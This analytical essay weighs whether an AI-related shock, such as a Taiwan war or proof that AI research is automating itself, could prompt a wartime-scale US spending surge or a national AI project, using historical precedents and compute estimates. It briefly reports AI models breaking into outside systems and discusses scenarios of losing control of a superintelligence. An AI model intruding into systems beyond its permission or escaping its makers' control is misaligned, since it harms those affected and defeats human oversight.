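The history of the atomic bomb partly supports them. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. That summer Congress transferred the technology from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the commission a legal monopoly. Fear of the technology had led to the commission's creation, and many supporters wanted it to restrain the military, but within a few years it was running a vast expansion of bomb production.

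Some small steps in 2026 could lead the same way. The NSA reportedly wanted cryptography research to continue only in a small team that worked with the government, which would have brought the research closer to state control without ending it. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would let a federal department decide what AI companies could develop. The bill's sponsors want that power to stop superintelligence, but a later administration could ask Congress to use the same department to win a race. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the cryptography findings by calling on the companies to act responsibly, and in the same statement he promised to ensure "America's leadership."

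There is good reason to doubt that fear will lead to a government project soon. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the government can license, inspect or restrict them far more cheaply than it can replace them. Trump also believes that the United States is well ahead, so he sees no need for a pause or a crash program. A Chinese breakthrough that ended this confidence would strengthen the case for a government project and make it much harder to win support for a unilateral American slowdown.

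## What kind of AI shock could cause a wartime-scale surge, and how much money would that be?

A build-up on the scale of the Korean War would, at its peak, add about $2.7 trillion a year to American defense spending, three times the current defense budget. Of the AI-related shocks that people in Washington worry about, only a war with China over Taiwan would be likely to meet all four conditions that held before earlier surges. Even then, most of the money would have to go to weapons, factories and power plants, because there wouldn't be enough chips to spend it on.

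### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Has a rival used force? | Would existing forces fail? | Would the president be convinced? | Is there enough to buy? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model clearly ahead | No | Only if the lead had military uses | Doubtful | Partly | Sputnik |
| Destructive attack using AI | Yes, if a state did it | Computer defenses might | Likely | Probably not | September 11 |
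| Proof that AI research is automating itself | No | Perhaps within a few years | Unclear | Partly | Soviet atomic bomb |
| War over Taiwan | Yes | Probably | Likely, if the United States fights | Yes, but slowly | Korea |

The closest AI equivalent to Sputnik would be a Chinese model that American laboratories could not match for a year. Chinese models are already causing some alarm. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models that anyone can download were close to the best in the world, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price customers wanted. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative." The committee compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid about $5 billion to remove. A similar response to Chinese models would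 cost billions of dollars, while one as large as the military response to Sputnik would cost about $150 billion a year.

The response might be larger if officials thought a lead in AI would itself decide a war. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage," a lead big enough to dominate the world. A president who thought China was a year from such a lead might act without waiting for an attack.

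But earlier fears of a decisive weapon produced programs only as large as the weapon required. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The project took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, when the war as a whole took more than a third. The defense budget stayed flat after the United States decided in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. There is also little sign yet of a rival AI effort that would justify such fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

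A destructive attack would frighten people more. If a hostile government used AI to cut off power to several American cities for a week, and officials expected more attacks, the first condition would hold. But the government would have trouble finding enough to buy. Repairing networks takes specialists and replacement equipment, and the Biden administration's estimate for replacing cryptography in the main civilian systems was only $7.1 billion over about a decade. Even a hundred times that would be roughly $70 billion a year. Congress might well spend more on ordinary military programs, as it did after September 11. Ramey's estimate for those attacks, 3.7 percent of GDP, would be about $1.1 trillion today, spread over several years. If criminals were responsible, or nobody could identify the attacker, the response would be harder to predict. If China were responsible, the attack might start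 a war, which would then determine the spending.

One possible shock that involves no attack is proof that AI research is automating itself. Researchers worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), calls the danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, and proposes a joint committee of the two houses, which would cost almost nothing. Conclusive proof may never come in a single moment, since AI coding agents already do much of the engineering and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop may be under way.

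The Soviet bomb of 1949 is the best parallel, because it also showed what might be possible in a few years. Proof of automation could likewise produce a plan that isn't carried out until a second shock, as happened with NSC-68 before the invasion of South Korea. A very fast feedback loop would also make new appropriations less useful, because a data center ordered after the proof might open too late to matter. The government would gain more by taking over chips already running.

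A war over Taiwan would most resemble the Korean War. China would have used force, American officials would fear for Japan and the Philippines, and the Pentagon would need more ships, aircraft and missiles than it has. The president's decision to fight would matter greatly, as Truman's did. A smaller move by China might not be enough to cause a surge. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in November of that year that China might blockade the island or restrict its shipping instead of invading. The Berlin crisis of 1961, in which neither side attacked the other, raised expected American defense spending by only 0.6 percent of GDP.

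Such a war would be only partly an AI shock. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the fighting would interrupt supply just as demand for military computing rose. The United States might have to ration chips, as it rationed tires after Pearl Harbor.

### The precedents at today's prices

The next table applies each precedent's share of GDP to an economy of $30 trillion.

| Precedent or comparison | Share of GDP (%) | Amount today ($bn a year) |
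|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4 | 120 |
| Military response to Sputnik, yearly average | 0.5 | 150 |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 0.7–0.8 | 210–240 |
| Private AI investment in the United States, 2026 | 2 | 600 |
| Current defense spending | 3 | 900 |
| Minimum for a large response | 5 | 1,500 |
| Korea, rise from FY1950 to FY1953 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Second World War, rise from FY1940 to FY1944 | 36 | 10,800 |

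The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion through 1945. It spent a little under half of that in its most expensive year, or 0.4 percent of that year's GDP of about $220 billion. The whole project cost about 0.9 percent of one year's GDP, which is $270 billion at today's scale. Adjusting only for inflation gives roughly $35 billion. The larger figure better measures the national effort, since the economy has grown far faster than prices, but it is a poor guide to what a similar project would need to buy.

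The Apollo figure covers all of NASA. In 1966 the agency spent $5.9 billion, or slightly more than 0.7 percent of an economy of a little over $800 billion. The moon program accounted for a little over half of that spending.

There are two reasonable ways to scale the Korean War buildup to today's economy. Defense spending rose from 5 percent of GDP to 14 percent in that buildup, and adding the same nine points now would raise spending by $2.7 trillion a year. Multiplying today's share of about 3 percent by the same factor of 2.8 would bring it to about 8.4 percent, an increase of $1.6 trillion a year. Adding points is probably the better method for a war with China, because China is richer relative to the United States than the Soviet Union was in 1950. Either increase would be several times larger than the one in the president's April 2026 military request, which CBO estimates would average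 $240 billion a year.

The first year of such a build-up would also cost much less than the peak. Outlays rose by only two points of GDP between FY1950 and FY1951, equivalent to $600 billion in today's economy.

By coincidence, $600 billion is also about what private investors are projected to spend on AI in the United States this year. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), reports that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and gives projections for 2026 of nearly $600 billion in the United States and over $1 trillion worldwide. As a share of GDP, the American projection is five times the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year and more than twice NASA's, so a federal AI program of the same relative size as either would be smaller than the private effort.

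### The plans that already exist

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known proposal in its November 2024 *Recommendations*, which asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating," the highest priority in the system that determines which defense orders manufacturers fill first. The commission asked for "associated funding" but named no sum.

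The commission has since emphasized narrower measures. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's AI industry and on Taiwan. The report's main proposal on chips, as Radio Free Asia summarizes it, would make exporters certify that sales to China do not use up capacity that American companies need.

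In *IV. The Project*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, rather than proposed, that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate "trillions for chips and power," a figure he did not break down. He thought private companies might do the work under government direction, much as Boeing does for the Pentagon.

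Aschenbrenner expected minds in Washington to change after frightening demonstrations, such as AI helping amateurs make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories could be the final trigger for a government project. Some of this has begun to happen. Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, and two laboratories found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, but neither event led to such a project. His deadline is still a year or two away.

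His main precedent is Covid. In early 2020 officials ignored the danger for weeks, and then Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP almost at once. This is an exception to the pattern in foreign threats, because no enemy had attacked and no general had asked for larger forces. But most of the money replaced lost wages and business income, which the Treasury could do by sending payments. Operation Warp Speed, the crash program to develop vaccines, cost under $20 billion in its first year. Covid is better evidence of what Congress might do if AI suddenly put millions of people out of work than of whether it would fund a trillion-dollar data center. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026.

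*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is closer to a working plan, with separate sections on who would own the project, how to pay for it and how to keep spies out. It focuses mainly on security and asserts that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. The funding section takes up about one of its 62 pages.

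These are closer to NSC-68, which argued for more spending but left others to work out what to buy. None is a ready plan like the Victory Program, which estimated both the forces needed and their cost.

The government could also gain influence over AI companies without a large appropriation. It has already bought shares in other technology businesses, including $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel and about $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump has reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI firms. One Senate bill would make certain AI companies give half their equity to a public fund. That would give the government a say in their work without a surge in the federal budget.

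### What could a national project build?

The most detailed numbers come from the research group Epoch AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a model a national project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the country's private AI computing and that spending would match the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

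Their first method starts with NASA's peak share of GDP and converts the money into computing.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending, for three years | $244 billion |
| Share that buys hardware | 80% |
| Computing per dollar of hardware | 22 billion operations a second, improving by 30% a year |
| Length of the training run | 100 days |
| Share of the chips' top speed achieved | 40% |
| Gain from using less precise arithmetic | Twofold |
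| **Total computing** | **1.2 × 10²⁹ operations** |

For their second method, they start from Nvidia's projected sales instead of the government's money. They assume that the project gets all the AI chips in the country, equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, around 10,000 times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and some 60,000 times what DeepSeek used for V3.

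The two methods give similar results because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on this hardware. The government's $244 billion would mostly replace private spending rather than add to it. Most of the gain would come from using everyone's chips for one model. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and move progress forward by about a year.

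They also thought electricity would not be a serious obstacle. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and noted that companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants for 2027. But their calculation seems to assume that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed use only 40 percent of their rated power. Chips in a large training run usually draw most of their rated power. At 80 percent of rated power, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, more than the planned gas plants could supply. The government could still spread the work across several sites or take power from existing plants, leaving less for other users.

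Berg and Ho themselves named other limits. Engineers need a series of smaller trial runs before they risk a huge one, and more money does not shorten those runs much. A large government order could push up the price of chips. A war over Taiwan, the most likely trigger for a wartime budget, would cut off much of the hardware that their estimate assumes.

### How much capacity is still idle?

About 15 percent of American workers were unemployed in 1940, compared with a little over 4 percent in 2025, so a large build-up would now have to hire people away from other work. The people most important for AI would be scarce even if unemployment were higher. Aschenbrenner's project needs only a few hundred top researchers, but nearly all of them are already building AI at private laboratories. Many electricians and power engineers are also busy with private data centers.

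Chips are the tightest limit. A new chip factory takes years to build, so in the short run extra government money would mostly go to outbidding other buyers. The commission's 2026 proposal identifies the scarce parts: advanced wafers, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that computing will keep growing quickly until the end of the decade, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

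Power equipment is also slow to arrive. Berg and Ho cite an earlier finding that plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. They expect government backing to shorten this, since officials could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Other buyers would then wait longer until manufacturers expanded production.

The Treasury also has less room to borrow and raise taxes than it had in 1940. Federal debt held by the public was 44 percent of GDP then and is about 100 percent now. Taxes have risen from 7 percent of GDP to around 17 percent, but the government still borrowed $1.8 trillion in FY2025, while the economy was growing. An extra $2.7 trillion would equal more than half of that year's revenue. The United States could probably borrow on that scale in a major war, since it did so in the 1940s, but it would pay more interest and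 would soon need higher taxes, as it did in 1950.

Private investment has therefore already used most of the idle capacity that an AI shock might have put to use. If the supply of chips is fixed for two years and the government buys $240 billion worth, companies get fewer or everyone pays more, but the country still has about the same number of chips.

But a government can also convert capacity already in use, as the United States did with its car factories in 1942. It could convert data centers much faster, because the chips that now run chatbots, recommend videos and write software can change tasks without new machine tools. These data centers are the country's largest reserve for an AI emergency. Using them would require legal powers and compensation more than new construction, so the federal budget might again understate the size of the mobilization.

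A crash in the AI industry would free more resources. The Congressional Research Service compares the current boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, all of which ended in sharp falls. If investors stopped paying for data centers, the government could draw on half-finished buildings, unemployed engineers and cheap chips. A shock after a crash could therefore produce a bigger federal program than the same shock would today.

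For now, an AI program alone could not use a wartime-scale budget. The minimum for a large response is $1.5 trillion a year, about 50% more than the whole world is expected to invest in AI in 2026. The United States would have to spend most of that money on things other than AI.

### The case against a crash program

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the strongest strategic objection. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. To do that, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. China and Russia would then have to regard an American project as a threat to their survival and act before it was finished, because afterward they would be helpless.

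A rival might therefore attack data centers or chip factories with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk a full nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project could stay secret, but this is very unlikely for something that uses as much power as a city. Or the rivals could believe they were going to win, which means that the United States might lose.

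They add two dangers inside the country. A system strong enough to defeat the Chinese military could also defeat the American one if its makers lost control of it. If the makers kept control, a handful of people would have more power than elections and courts could check. Racing makes both dangers worse because it rewards speed and secrecy.

History gives some reason to doubt that rivals would attack. NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union even though the Soviet atomic arsenal was still small. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the United States expected to keep its own deterrent, while a country facing superintelligence might not. But their argument also depends on a borrowed assumption that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against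 superintelligence. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, and the United States has less reason to build one in a hurry.

Covert sabotage is more likely than a missile strike because it is cheaper and easier to deny. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which governments keep AI progress slow by threatening to damage each other's projects. This arrangement could be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and was able to damage them. It would be hard to keep security tight enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting foreign governments in. Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as carrying a high risk of war, of losing control of AI and of permanent bad government, but a low risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists. They work at the Machine Intelligence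 Research Institute, which favors an international halt, so they were unlikely to approve of a race.

Others object to the comparison with the atomic bomb, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright made in February 2025 when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy is useful for showing the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person, whether a president with launch codes or the head of an AI company. But she points out that a company's decision does its harm later, through the people who use the model. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a product release. A secret government laboratory could keep its own models off the market, but it would do nothing about the powerful ones that companies had already sold or given away.

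### How supporters answer

Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative to a government project is worse. He expects private laboratories to lose their models to Chinese spies, and he thinks only a government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to prevent it. He would also rather have superintelligence under a chain of command subject to courts and elections than under "random CEOs." He argues that a clear American lead would make safety easier, because the project could stop for a few months after an alarming test result, while competing companies could not.

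Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out three more arguments for it. AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so people lose out with every year of delay. Researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

The most basic disagreement is about what each government would do if it trusted the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the supporters' view with a game. Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both held back than if both raced.

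Katzke and Futerman think the payoffs are different, because even the winner of a race might lose control of what it built. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. A government now does best to hold back if its rival does too, and races only out of fear that the rival will race. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than two in three. The scores are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but the need for confidence in the rival explains why both sides care so much about inspection. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would be large and distinctive enough for outsiders to detect. Supporters of a race doubt that anyone could be two-thirds sure that Beijing would hold back.

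Supporters also say the project is coming whether or not it is wise. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this by pointing to electricity, aerospace and the internet. One reader replied that AI has a bottleneck those industries lacked, the giant training cluster, which a government could monitor and control much as it controls uranium enrichment. That is a good reason to think a government project is possible, but it doesn't make one necessary, because the government could regulate the clusters instead.

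Aschenbrenner's point about spies is the hardest to dismiss, but it supports guarding the laboratories before expanding them. Guards, vetting and secure data centers would cost a small fraction of what a national project would, and would be useful whether the government later chose to race, regulate or negotiate. If Chinese agents can copy the best American models, spending $240 billion a year to build a better one would give China that model too.
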